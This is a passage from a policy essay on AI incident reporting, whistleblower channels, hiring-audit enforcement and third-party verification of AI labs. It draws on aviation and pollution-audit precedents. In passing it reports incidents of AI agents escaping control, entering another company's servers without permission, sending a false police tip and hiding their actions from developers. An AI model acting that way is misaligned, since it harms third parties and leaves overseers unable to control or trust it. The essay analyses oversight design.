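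He rejects the word "whistleblower" because he revealed no company secrets. California's SB 53 would have given him little protection anyway. It forbids developers to retaliate against employees who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the law protects only employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and it does not cover posts on social media or conversations with journalists.

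Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. An engineer who trains models, as Coxon did for most of his career, may well not qualify. In November, Newsom's panel recommended that the state extend the protections to contractors and former employees.

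The AI Office's whistleblower tool is open to more people. Engineers, contractors and compliance staff with a professional connection to a provider can use it in any EU language, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*. They write to a secure inbox and can answer officials' follow-up questions without giving their names. The tool is well suited to catching incidents that developers miss or keep quiet about, since an engineer can report one without first persuading the company's lawyers to do so. The Commission does not appear to have released any figures on its use, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone has used it. From 1 January 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymised yearly figures on employee reports.

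### Telling the government first

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic reported a serious matter to the US government, though no reporting law required them to. On 5 December they announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on OpenAI's website, they say they "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They cite no law. A mathematical discovery in which no model misbehaved does not fit any of California's four kinds of critical safety incident, and the EU's definition of a serious incident requires harm.

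VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had used private contacts at the NSA and CAISI to tell the agencies about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The talks had been going on since the summer. The administration asked the companies to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did.

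*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, who leads the administration's AI task force, linked the companies' cooperation to the White House accord. But the companies did not sign the accord until September, so it cannot explain why the talks began.

The reporting formula explains more. A flaw in widely used cryptography is not an AI developer's fault, so disclosing it does the developer little harm. The NSA also has the expertise to judge the finding and the authority to warn the people who must act on it, while a state emergency agency could offer neither. This supports the hopeful view that companies go to public bodies they find useful, and also the view that they go first to officials they already know.

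Fear may also have played a part. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He likens this to a secret regulatory regime. If he is right, a developer has good reason to keep the NSA informed even where no statute requires it, much as nuclear operators cooperated with one another under a regulator that could close their plants.

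The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders cannot judge how promptly they reported them. Their statement mentions no government except the American one. The public first heard on 2 December, when the NSA urged operators of sensitive networks to speed up their move to newer encryption and cited private disclosures from AI companies, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The same day, the NSA and two other federal offices separately said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The mixed messages left even security experts unsure how serious the problem was. Banks, hospitals and other organisations that depend on the affected cryptography had heard nothing about the problem before that day.

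## Whether AI users turn to oversight bodies

A hospital that depends on weak encryption employs technicians who will read an official warning, but a person harmed by an AI system usually has no such help and may not know that software was involved. Other AI users are organisations that apply AI to people, such as an employer whose software ranks job applicants. Their main contact with a regulator is being inspected by it, so they have reasons to avoid it that the applicants don't share.

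New York City's law on hiring software, Local Law 144, affects both AI developers and users. The city adopted it in 2021 and has enforced it since 5 July 2023, so it has a longer record than any law on frontier models. Academic researchers and state auditors have each tested how it works.

### What the hiring law requires

New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools that score, rank or classify candidates for a job or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates in the city that it will use the tool and what the tool assesses (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per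 day.

The auditor works out an impact ratio for each sex and ethnic group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.35 ÷ 0.50, or 0.70. Under a long-standing American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.80 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer may keep using a tool that scores 0.70 as long as it publishes the figure. Legislators expected publication to discourage the use of biased tools, because applicants would avoid employers that used them and the fear of a discrimination case would push employers to buy fairer ones.

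Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. Under the department's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The law therefore doesn't cover an employer that gives the software's score the same weight as an interview, though it can cover a competitor using the same software.

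### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues asked 155 Cornell University students to act as job seekers and look for the required documents (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on two job sites. The researchers checked what the students found, then wrote to the employers and obtained two more audits.

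Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice to candidates, and 11 had posted both. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it leans towards professional jobs. The students could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies.

These numbers look damning, but Wright and colleagues argue that nobody can say how many of the other employers broke the law. They list seven possible reasons why an outsider might find nothing:

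- the employer uses no such tool;
- it uses one but has not heard of the law;
- it has decided that its tool falls outside the law;
- it is still looking for an auditor;
- it has an audit and is keeping the results back;
- it sends its notices by email or post;
- it has published the documents where hardly anyone would find them.

Some of these cases are lawful and others are not, but outsiders cannot tell which. The researchers call this state "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that complied, but they cannot calculate a compliance rate because they don't know how many employers the law covers. Later writers have missed this. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), a study of Barcelona's public employment agency, repeats the 5% figure as if the law covered all 391 employers.

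The employers' replies suggest that the third reason is common. Of the 26 that answered the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but avoided using them for jobs in New York City. If so, the law changed the company's conduct without producing any document for the department to read.

The published audits may also overrepresent favorable results. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.80. In a companion study, people who work for audit firms said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, score below 0.80. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer in New York had posted an audit with ratios below 0.80 for two groups, but took it down before the students began their search. It did not answer when the researchers asked why.

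Employers may avoid publishing audits under New York City's Local Law 144 because a rejected applicant could use a published impact ratio of 0.70 as evidence in a discrimination suit. Not publishing costs at most about $547,500 a year, if the city finds one violation every day and always charges the maximum. The compliance site RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) puts the price of an audit at $10,000 to $75,000 or more. An employer comparing only the audit price with the penalty would therefore not buy even a $10,000 audit unless it saw at least about a 2% chance of the full penalty. For a $75,000 audit, the chance would have to be about 14%. The risk of a lawsuit raises both thresholds.

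Even an honest audit may tell applicants little. In Barcelona, women made up 51.5% of the people registered with the employment agency and 49.8% of those hired, a gap that is not statistically significant. *Applied and Filtered* concludes that a check limited to such totals, like the one New York requires, would have found no problem with the system. Looking at each stage separately, however, the researchers found impact ratios between the sexes of 0.79 in shortlists for mid-salary jobs and 0.76 in shortlists for full-time ones, both below the usual threshold of 0.8. Even a well-meaning employer in New York could therefore publish everything the law requires and still leave out the stage where applicants are screened out.

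### Two complaints in two years

The department mostly waits for complaints. Wright and colleagues knew of none by June 2024. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. RiskTemplate reports two complaints about hiring tools over those two years. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), written by lawyers who advise employers, says only that there were "very few".

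The auditors tested the complaint system by making 12 calls to 311, the city's telephone line for all public services. Three calls reached the department and eight went to the state's labour department. In the remaining call, the operator told the caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law, as Timko and Schmidt also report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for a firm that sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper also reports that 75% of the calls did not reach the department.

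Misdirected calls explain only part of the low count. If both recorded complaints had come by phone and callers had succeeded as often as the auditors did, that would mean about eight attempts, still very few in a city of several million workers.

The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, including possible problems with the independence of the companies' auditors, the data those auditors used and where employers had posted the results. The department had not followed its own workbook for such reviews or asked the city's technology office for help.

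How the department chose its 32 companies may matter more than what it missed. It took them from lists of employers with published audits, made by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group. Every company it checked had thus made some effort to comply, and employers that had published nothing faced no risk from the check. Officials learned least about the employers with the most to hide, and voluntary reporting by AI developers was likely to have the same result.

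Disagreement about the department's powers may have contributed to this. Wright and colleagues wrote that the department cannot legally investigate without a complaint, whereas the state's auditors concluded that it can but rarely does. The department told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do much more than answer complaints. It accepted 10 of their 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It rejected a recommendation to study why so few people complain.

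Employers have taken the audit seriously, but they have turned to their lawyers about it. DLA Piper suggests that companies consider having outside counsel review their existing audits under legal privilege, which keeps the findings confidential, and fixing any gaps before the city finds them. This might well improve some hiring tools, but employers who do it are relying on their lawyers, whom the department cannot question, rather than on the department.

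Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official, became the department's commissioner early in 2026, and the mayor plans to add 71 posts to its staff of 450, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026). A new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists will help build cases. In the autumn the department also warned companies against using algorithms in ways that harm consumers or workers. Employers that ignored the law while the department waited for complaints may soon have to reassess their chances of getting caught.

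### The same office, under other laws

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection received 2,519 complaints about matters other than AI in 2024, according to its *Worker Protection Data 2024*. Delivery workers made 1,007 of them and freelancers 763, while 437 concerned sick leave and 208 the city's rules on predictable working hours. These figures are a useful control for complaints about AI, because the city, the officials and much of the complaint system were the same.

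Distrust of the department therefore can't be the main reason so few people complain about hiring software, unless people trust it with their wages but not with their job applications. A better explanation seems to be that the wrong is harder to detect. A delivery worker can see that a payment is short and knows who owes it. A rejected applicant seldom learns why, and few employers post anything disclosing that they used software. The students in the Cornell study clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, often without finding one. Only 31% of the documents they thought might be audits were audits. Unlike ordinary applicants, the students had training and knew what to look for.

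Workers who complain about pay can also receive money. In September 2026 the department announced a settlement with the delivery company DoorDash that includes $115 million for more than 260,000 workers, or about $440 each. The settlement came too late to explain the complaints of 2024, but it shows what the office can obtain for workers. Local Law 144 offers a job applicant much less. It gives no right to sue, sets fines for the employer rather than compensation for the applicant, and does not require the employer to stop using a biased tool. Applicants also have no general right to have a person assess their application instead, according to Wright and colleagues. In the formula, b is therefore close to zero for the person who complains.

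An easier complaint form helps a little. Complaints about working hours rose 30%, from 159 in 2023 to 206 in 2024, and officials partly credited a better online system, according to testimony in citymeetings.nyc's *Fair Workweek complaint statistics for recent years* (2025). But workers already used that law. Better forms and correctly routed calls would probably bring in only a few more complaints about hiring software.

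### Complaining to Brussels

The EU now also has a form for complaints about AI. Consumers, companies, public interest groups and anyone else with grounds to think that a company has broken the AI Act can use the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, according to Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka. They can write in any official EU language but must give their names and contact details.

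The tool accepts complaints only about AI systems that the AI Office alone supervises. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, these are mainly systems built by the same company that trained the model behind them, as many chatbots are, and AI inside the largest platforms and search engines, such as Facebook, YouTube and Google Search. People with a complaint about any other AI system, such as software that a local employer uses, must find the right national authority.

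The form also excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which contain the duties of general-purpose model providers, including the duty to report serious incidents. A programmer who uses RubyGems and thinks OpenAI should have reported its agents' activity there cannot make that complaint through the form.

Two other channels cover those duties, but few people qualify for them. The AI Office's whistleblower tool is open only to insiders. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) is for companies that build their own AI products on someone else's model. The independent researchers who exposed the German wiki episode would qualify for neither. Outsiders like them have done the most to uncover incidents. They could still write to the AI Office or go to the press, but they have no formal channel for complaints.

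Companies that do qualify have good reasons not to complain. A company that builds an advertising tool on a large developer's model depends on that developer. To complain, it must send a signed form under its own name. The Commission keeps the data for ten years after it closes the file, and the developer can read the file to defend itself. PPC Land expects this to limit how often companies use the channel. Macaulay's manufacturers faced a similar problem, since a lawsuit usually ended the relationship with a supplier.

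Even a full count of complaints would cover only four months of enforcement, so the tool's design is easier to judge than its use. A person who complains gets a reference number, confidential handling and a message if the matter is outside the office's remit. With the person's consent, the office may pass the complaint to a national authority. Under Article 85 of the AI Act, supervisors take the complaint into account as information, but the person is not entitled to a ruling on their own case.

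Older European laws give individuals more recourse. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, a person can complain to a national data protection authority, which must tell them the outcome. If the authority ignores the complaint for three months, the person can go to court. The Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, lets users take disputes over deleted posts or suspended accounts to an independent body. That body cannot force the platform to comply, but users get a decision on their own case.

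### Where people harmed by chatbots have gone

People who say a chatbot harmed them have filed private lawsuits against the companies. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI over alleged harm to ChatGPT users, relying on general consumer law, much as California did a month later over the July breach.

The new safety laws would have done little to help these people. In California, one user's death after months of conversations with a chatbot would not normally count as a critical safety incident. The family could still write to Cal OES, but the office would not have to review the letter. The European definition of a serious incident is wide enough to include such a death, but the complaints tool does not cover the duties that use this definition, so the family would have to allege a breach of another part of the Act, such as its ban on harmful manipulation.

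Through a lawsuit, people harmed by AI can seek compensation, have their own lawyer and ask a judge to order a company to hand over documents. Courts and attorneys general are public institutions that no AI company chose, so these people do use imposed bodies, but they go to old ones with familiar powers. This fits the response of the Pakistani villagers, who expected to use the state's courts more once they heard that cases were moving faster. It also fits Boettke and colleagues' idea of stickiness, so it does not favour one explanation over the other.

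The AI Incident Database, a public website run by a non-profit organisation, lets anyone submit a case of harm from AI, and volunteer editors review the submissions. Most entries rest on news reports, so the database better reflects what journalists have noticed than what victims would report. Submitting a case does not get the victim an answer from the company.

### Ignorance, lack of remedy or distrust

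Ignorance is the best-supported explanation for the low number of complaints. The missing notices, the students' failed searches and the comptroller's finding that the department did little outreach all support it. Much of this evidence suggests that people didn't know a tool had been used, which would keep them from complaining even if they knew the office existed. The explanation is still unproved, because the department refused to investigate why complaints were low and nobody has asked rejected applicants what they knew.

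Lack of a remedy may also discourage AI users from turning to oversight bodies. People complain in large numbers where they can recover wages, and they sue where they can win damages. Both facts fit this explanation, but they don't separate the effect of a remedy from the effect of visible harm, because the victims in these cases can also see the harm. A fairer test would compare two groups who know about a wrong, only one of which stands to gain by reporting it.

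Distrust is the least supported explanation. New York's other complaint figures are evidence against a general distrust of the office, but distrust could still matter in particular settings. An applicant may fear that a complaint will reach future employers, and the EU tool's requirement to give a name could deter people for the same reason. These guesses are reasonable, but no data support them.

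Organisations that use AI on others have a simpler reason to avoid oversight, since publishing an audit could only hurt them. Most employers who answered the Cornell researchers knew enough about the law to say it did not cover them, and the rules let them decide that unchallenged.

Illinois may soon provide a better test. Since 1 January 2026, its human rights law has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and required them to tell employees when they use it in decisions the law covers. Failing to give notice is itself a civil rights violation. Complaints go to the state's Department of Human Rights, which already handled discrimination cases, so people don't have to learn about a new office. But in June 2026 the state postponed the detailed rules on notice, which were still in draft. Connecticut will require notice from October 2027. Its legislators dropped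 a plan to make employers give the main reasons for rejecting someone, so applicants there will learn that software was involved but not whether it determined the outcome.

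## What follows for rules imposed on AI labs

Connecticut's notice rule should help job applicants there, since people can't complain about a tool they don't know about. Similarly, officials who oversee AI labs hear of most incidents only if the developer decides that the law covers them. Legislators can influence that decision by choosing which events must be reported and which office receives the reports. They can also decide who checks developers' claims and how much of that work to leave to private firms.

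### Which events to report

SB 53 requires few reports about anything short of a casualty or a disaster, so OpenAI may not have had to report any of its more than 80 losses of control to the state. An office that receives reports only about disasters will learn of them at the same time as the public.

Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report the events most likely to change how the government or the public sees the risks. An event would qualify if it was unexpected, showed advanced ability in a dangerous field such as biology or hacking, or exposed a failure of safety or security. Model theft and loss of control would count even if they harmed nobody.

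This test would have covered the Hugging Face break-in, but like California's, it relies on a company lawyer's judgment, in this case about what counts as unexpected. In the reporting formula, any doubt about whether an event is reportable lowers the expected penalty for not reporting it. Legislators could add a plainer rule about something an engineer can observe, such as an agent entering a computer system without permission. That rule would cover most of the escapes of 2026 without an argument about deception. It would miss the false tip to the Philadelphia police, because anyone may fill in a public web form, so the law would still need a broader category.

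A lower threshold means a state office has more reports to read, but the number looks manageable. METR documented 44 incidents at four companies early in the year, and OpenAI alone counted more than 80, so the office might expect hundreds of reports a year. It is harder to find staff who can tell a broken test from a model that hid what it did.

Developers would also have to report more. Arnold and Llerena suggest collecting most information at regular intervals, but asking for a short notice of urgent events first and the details later. They would let companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that nobody suffers for having found a problem. The expert panel that advised Governor Newsom in November wants a wider range of reportable incidents and a 48-hour deadline for critical ones, down from 15 days, according to CalMatters. The two proposals are compatible if the law requires only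 a brief notice within the 48 hours.

Lower thresholds can also discourage developers from looking for problems. If a duty covers only what a developer finds, a developer that looks less hard has less to report. Arnold and Llerena make this point about risk assessments and want the law to set minimum requirements for them. The same applies to monitoring, since OpenAI and Anthropic both took months to notice some of what their agents had done.

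People who expect imposed oversight bodies to have little practical effect would predict more reports, but vague ones. Reynard, the director of NASA's aviation reporting scheme, gives them some support in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*. He warns that compulsory systems may have this result because senders doubt how officials will use their reports. A vague report still has some value if the office that receives it can demand more information, but Cal OES would need new investigative powers to do that.

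A duty to report small events seems to pose only a minor risk of crowding out the warnings that developers now exchange voluntarily. None of the Frontier Model Forum's published examples concerns a member's own escaped agents, so there is little voluntary sharing of that kind to lose.

### The reporting system that pilots trusted

About fifty years ago, American aviation officials had to decide who should receive safety reports. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that the crew's airline had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

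The US civil aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), opened its own reporting programme in May 1975. It offered not to discipline people who promptly reported an incident, unless the incident involved a crime, an accident, recklessness, wilful misconduct or gross negligence. According to Reynard, people in aviation still had misgivings, because the agency that collected the reports also enforced the rules. The FAA then asked NASA to take over. NASA researched human error and had no power to punish pilots. The FAA-funded Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976.

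People who file reports get two kinds of protection. Under use immunity, which a federal regulation has guaranteed since 1979, the FAA will not use a report, or anything it learns from the report, against the sender. Under transactional immunity, the FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule but will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence. NASA's staff phone the sender if they need to know more. Then they remove the names of people and companies and mail the identifying strip back to the sender as proof of filing. Reports of crimes and accidents get neither protection, and NASA passes them on with the names attached.

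Establishing the waiver of punishment took a "significant bureaucratic battle", according to the pilots' association AOPA. In 1979 the FAA narrowed it. A pilot now keeps the waiver only if the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime, accident or lack of competence, and came after five years with no other violation. The pilot must also file a report within 10 days. Reynard thinks the original, more generous waiver would eventually have brought down the scheme, because the FAA also needed to enforce its rules. He thinks such a system could begin without a waiver, but that use immunity is essential.

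NASA received 1,464 reports in the first quarter of its aviation safety reporting system, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976). It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, and the total has passed 2.3 million. In February 2026 it received 8,846, a little over half of them from airline and air taxi pilots. Reynard found that people admitted human error in more than 70% of the reports from the first 19 years.

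Reporters also see results. In the first quarter, NASA's staff sent 130 warnings about possible hazards. The FAA and others replied to 108 and were acting on 70. Warnings have not kept pace with reports, and the staff issued only 36 warnings in February 2026. Many reports may now describe hazards that the staff already know about. But Reynard writes that his staff could not say what a "trivial" report was, because one that looked unimportant could reveal a real problem when they read it with others.

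NASA's *ASRS* attributes much of the scheme's acceptance to an industry-wide advisory committee, whose members promoted it in their unions and associations. This supports the idea that people use an oversight body when their peers vouch for it. Enforcement mattered too, because the waiver is valuable only to a pilot who might otherwise lose a licence.

Most of this history comes from NASA, which runs the scheme and has reason to present it well. The FAA had already offered a waiver in 1975, so sending reports to NASA instead of the FAA probably did much to win pilots over. But NASA also brought stronger confidentiality and the advisory committee, and nobody can separate the effects of these changes.

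### Why AI labs are harder to protect than pilots

NASA can keep a pilot's report anonymous because there are thousands of pilots. Only about ten companies build the most advanced AI models, so a description of an AI agent's escape would often identify the company to anyone in the field, even with the names removed.

AI safety laws also put the duty to report on companies, which have more to lose than a pilot. The FAA could promise leniency because it controlled the punishment pilots feared most. A developer that reports an incident to Cal OES also has to worry about customers, investors, private lawsuits and prosecutors. California's suit against OpenAI does not rest on SB 53, so a promise of leniency from Cal OES would not have prevented it. Only a statute that bound prosecutors and courts could give a developer protection like a pilot's, and legislators would struggle to defend such a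 law to people the developer had harmed.

An AI scheme with NASA's exclusions would probably not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, in which agents entered another company's servers without permission. It would suit escapes that did no damage, which officials hear about least.

No American office is an obvious counterpart to NASA. CAISI has the expertise, but it now works closely with the White House. Cal OES cannot prosecute anyone, but it may pass reports to other agencies. In Europe, the AI Office is in the same position as the FAA in 1975, because it can fine the companies that report to it.

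Individual engineers resemble pilots more closely than labs do. If engineers could report near misses to a neutral office, they would not have to persuade the company's lawyers first. NASA already runs a similar system for railway workers with the Federal Railroad Administration. On small teams, colleagues might guess who had sent a report, which would limit the protection, but use immunity and a bar on retaliation would still help the sender.

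Many airlines also run their own reporting programmes. According to NASA's paper, a company may be tempted to suppress information that makes it look bad or puts it at a competitive disadvantage, and other companies never learn from information it doesn't share. OpenAI's scheme for publishing model misbehaviour has the same limits. Most of the airline programmes support sharing their data with NASA, and a legislature could ask AI developers to share theirs with a common database.

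An AI law could bar officials from using a prompt report of a near miss against its sender while keeping penalties for hiding an incident. In the reporting formula, this keeps the fine for not reporting and removes most of the extra risk that comes from reporting. Supporters of strong enforcement may still object that immunity removes the threat that makes companies report. In aviation, however, the FAA kept its power to punish deliberate violations and accidents, and reports continued to grow after the waiver was narrowed in 1979.

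### Who chooses and pays the checker

Reports cover only what a developer has noticed and decided to disclose, so several laws and proposals add an outside check. But the developer usually chooses and pays the checker. METR staff have described a "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs they evaluate. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues measured how this kind of pressure affects audits and tested a remedy.

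Researchers worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, in western India. Since 1996 the state had required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit, for which auditors visited three times a year and measured the pollution in the plant's waste water and chimney gases. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their certificates for false reports, but the plants hired and paid them. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees, then roughly $480, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. So many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

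The economists took all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly assigned about half of them to a new system for two years. They chose an auditor for each of these plants at random and paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

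| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings that auditors placed just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings that the re-checks found there | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of any pollutant that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported 93% of particle readings as within the limit, while the re-checks found 59% above it. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution where the plant had not hired them, so the new system did not simply attract more honest auditors.

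The plants' emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. J-PAL, the research network that supported the work, puts the fall at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. In 2015 the state began using software to assign auditors at random.

The trial tested its changes together, so it cannot show whether random assignment would have worked without the re-checks or the higher pay. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change needs the others. An auditor with a guaranteed fee could still take a bribe if nobody repeated the measurements, and a re-check matters less to an auditor whose next job depends on pleasing the plant.

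The new system did not significantly increase the share of eligible plants that submitted an audit, and about 30% submitted none each year. Better auditing therefore does little about companies that don't submit audits, a problem New York also had with hiring software. The reform also depended on a regulator that acted when readings were bad. In the year before the trial, about a tenth of the plants that submitted audits had their water or electricity cut off at least once as a penalty.

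California's panel recommends that the state license verifiers and consider assigning them to developers. The Gujarat result is the best evidence for assigning verifiers, but the panel's version is weaker than the one tested there. The panel proposes a levy on the fees that AI companies pay auditors, which implies that developers would keep paying them, and CalMatters' list of the recommendations doesn't include repeat testing of the verifiers' work.

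Methods for verifying AI are also less settled than methods for measuring smoke. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant, a standard way to measure it and dozens of audit firms. Few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and they do not agree on what a safe result looks like. They also depend on the companies they evaluate. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*. A central fund could pay for the computing, but evaluators would still depend on OpenAI because it owns the models.

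Trust may get an evaluator better access on a first visit. Defenders of informal networks would say that METR got inside four companies because they trusted it, and that an assigned stranger would see only what the law required. But an arrangement that depends on trust lets a developer drop an evaluator whose findings it dislikes, and the Gujarat auditors' excellent relations with the plants did not make their audits accurate. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the panel recommends a legal right to sufficient access, with unredacted findings going to the state. A state could also keep some of the benefit of trust by choosing verifiers at random from a short list of skilled ones and having a second repeat some of the first one's tests.

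### How much to leave to private regulators

Governments could hand over more than testing to private regulators. In 2019 Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who later sat on Newsom's panel, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. Under their plan, a government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company must buy oversight from one of these regulators. A company can change regulators, and the government can withdraw the licence of a regulator whose clients do too much harm.

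The proposal responds to a real problem, since AI changes faster than legislation and governments struggle to hire people who understand it. Private regulators could pay more, try new methods and work across borders. They would have reason to keep oversight cheap to compete with each other and effective to keep their licences.

Gujarat shows the danger of the first of those incentives. Plants there shopped for lenient auditors, and a reputation for leniency brought an auditor more business. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar finding on credit ratings. When an agency paid by the companies it rated had more business at stake, its ratings differed more from those of an investor-funded agency.

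In a regulatory market, the government's threat to withdraw a private regulator's licence has to outweigh the regulator's temptation to go easy on the developers who pay it. For that threat to work, officials must be able to see when a regulator is failing. They can count car accidents or bad loans, but the disasters that AI laws are meant to prevent have not happened yet, so a careless regulator could have the same clean record as a careful one for years. The market would also be tiny. If ten developers shared three regulators, each regulator would lose about a third of its income when one client left.

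Random assignment would remove most of the reward for leniency, but it would also end the competition that Hadfield and Clark hoped would improve the service. Newsom's panel seems to have moved in this direction. Its proposal, like a regulatory market, has licensed private verifiers turn public standards into test procedures, but it asks the state to consider choosing which verifier each lab gets.

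California has already considered something close to the original idea. An early version of SB 813, a bill by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models for renewable three-year terms. If someone sued over an injury involving a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The presumption, which legislators later removed, would have given developers a strong reason to seek a certificate. But it could also have let a weak certificate protect developers from claims by people their models had hurt, much as complaint procedures came to protect American employers in discrimination cases.

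### What the current proposals rely on

| Proposal | Status on 5 December 2026 | Who chooses the outside checker | Strongest measure against a developer | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in September; the state must write the rules for verifiers by January 2028 | The developer, if it wants one | None for going without | GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026); CIO Dive |
| California's *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* | Recommendations, published in November | The state, possibly | Immediate shutdown order | CalMatters; UA.News |
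| Open letter to the European Council | Appeal to EU leaders, November | EU officials would verify claims themselves | Removal from the market and fines, under existing law | Uuk |

SB 813 as signed comes closest to the view that networks determine whether people rely on an oversight body. The state will designate independent verification organisations and set rules on their competence and independence, and AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. Developers do not have to use either, and Senator Jerry McNerney's office calls SB 813 a "voluntary flexible framework". The law relies on developers to seek out verifiers that customers, insurers and peers respect. The main legal benefit to developers is that a court may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence. Verifiers may take payment from the developer at "reasonable market rates" so long as the result does not affect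 the fee, but in Gujarat the market rate for audits was too low to pay for honest work.

The November recommendations rely mainly on enforcement. The state would set baseline standards, require independent checks throughout a model's development and gain the power to limit the use of AI to build more powerful AI. Officials could order a shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of a model. The order would take effect before a court reviewed it. Cal OES would have to investigate afterwards and update its safety guidance.

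These powers would make candid reporting riskier for developers, because a report might give officials grounds for a shutdown. Neither the governor's announcement nor CalMatters' list includes immunity for developers that report early. The plan instead relies on verifiers to find what developers don't disclose. This raises the chance of exposure in the reporting formula and makes the verifiers' quality and independence much more important.

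The panel considered only catastrophic risk, so its plan would not directly help rejected job applicants or people harmed by chatbots. Its members reply that accredited auditors would make it easier to test for other harms later.

The European letter also relies on enforcement. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three groups that work on AI policy, wrote it with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They ask EU leaders to ensure that the Commission follows up its questions to developers with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. Like the sceptics, they distrust paperwork. The strictest duties in the AI Act depend on what developers declare about themselves, so they ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. This would help the AI Office, which in November had to ask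 OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had. The letter is less helpful on early warnings, because a tougher AI Office would make sending them even less comfortable.

Developers have become more open to outside checks. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they will commit to third-party monitoring, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. The experiments on chosen rules suggest that such support helps most where penalties are weak, so it could make SB 813 work better than its text implies. But it is easier to support monitoring in general than to support a monitor that someone else has picked.

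California's legislators return to Sacramento on 7 December and can then introduce bills based on the report. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with them to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". His statement did not mention state-assigned verifiers. That recommendation has the strongest experimental support, but the panel asked the state only to consider it.
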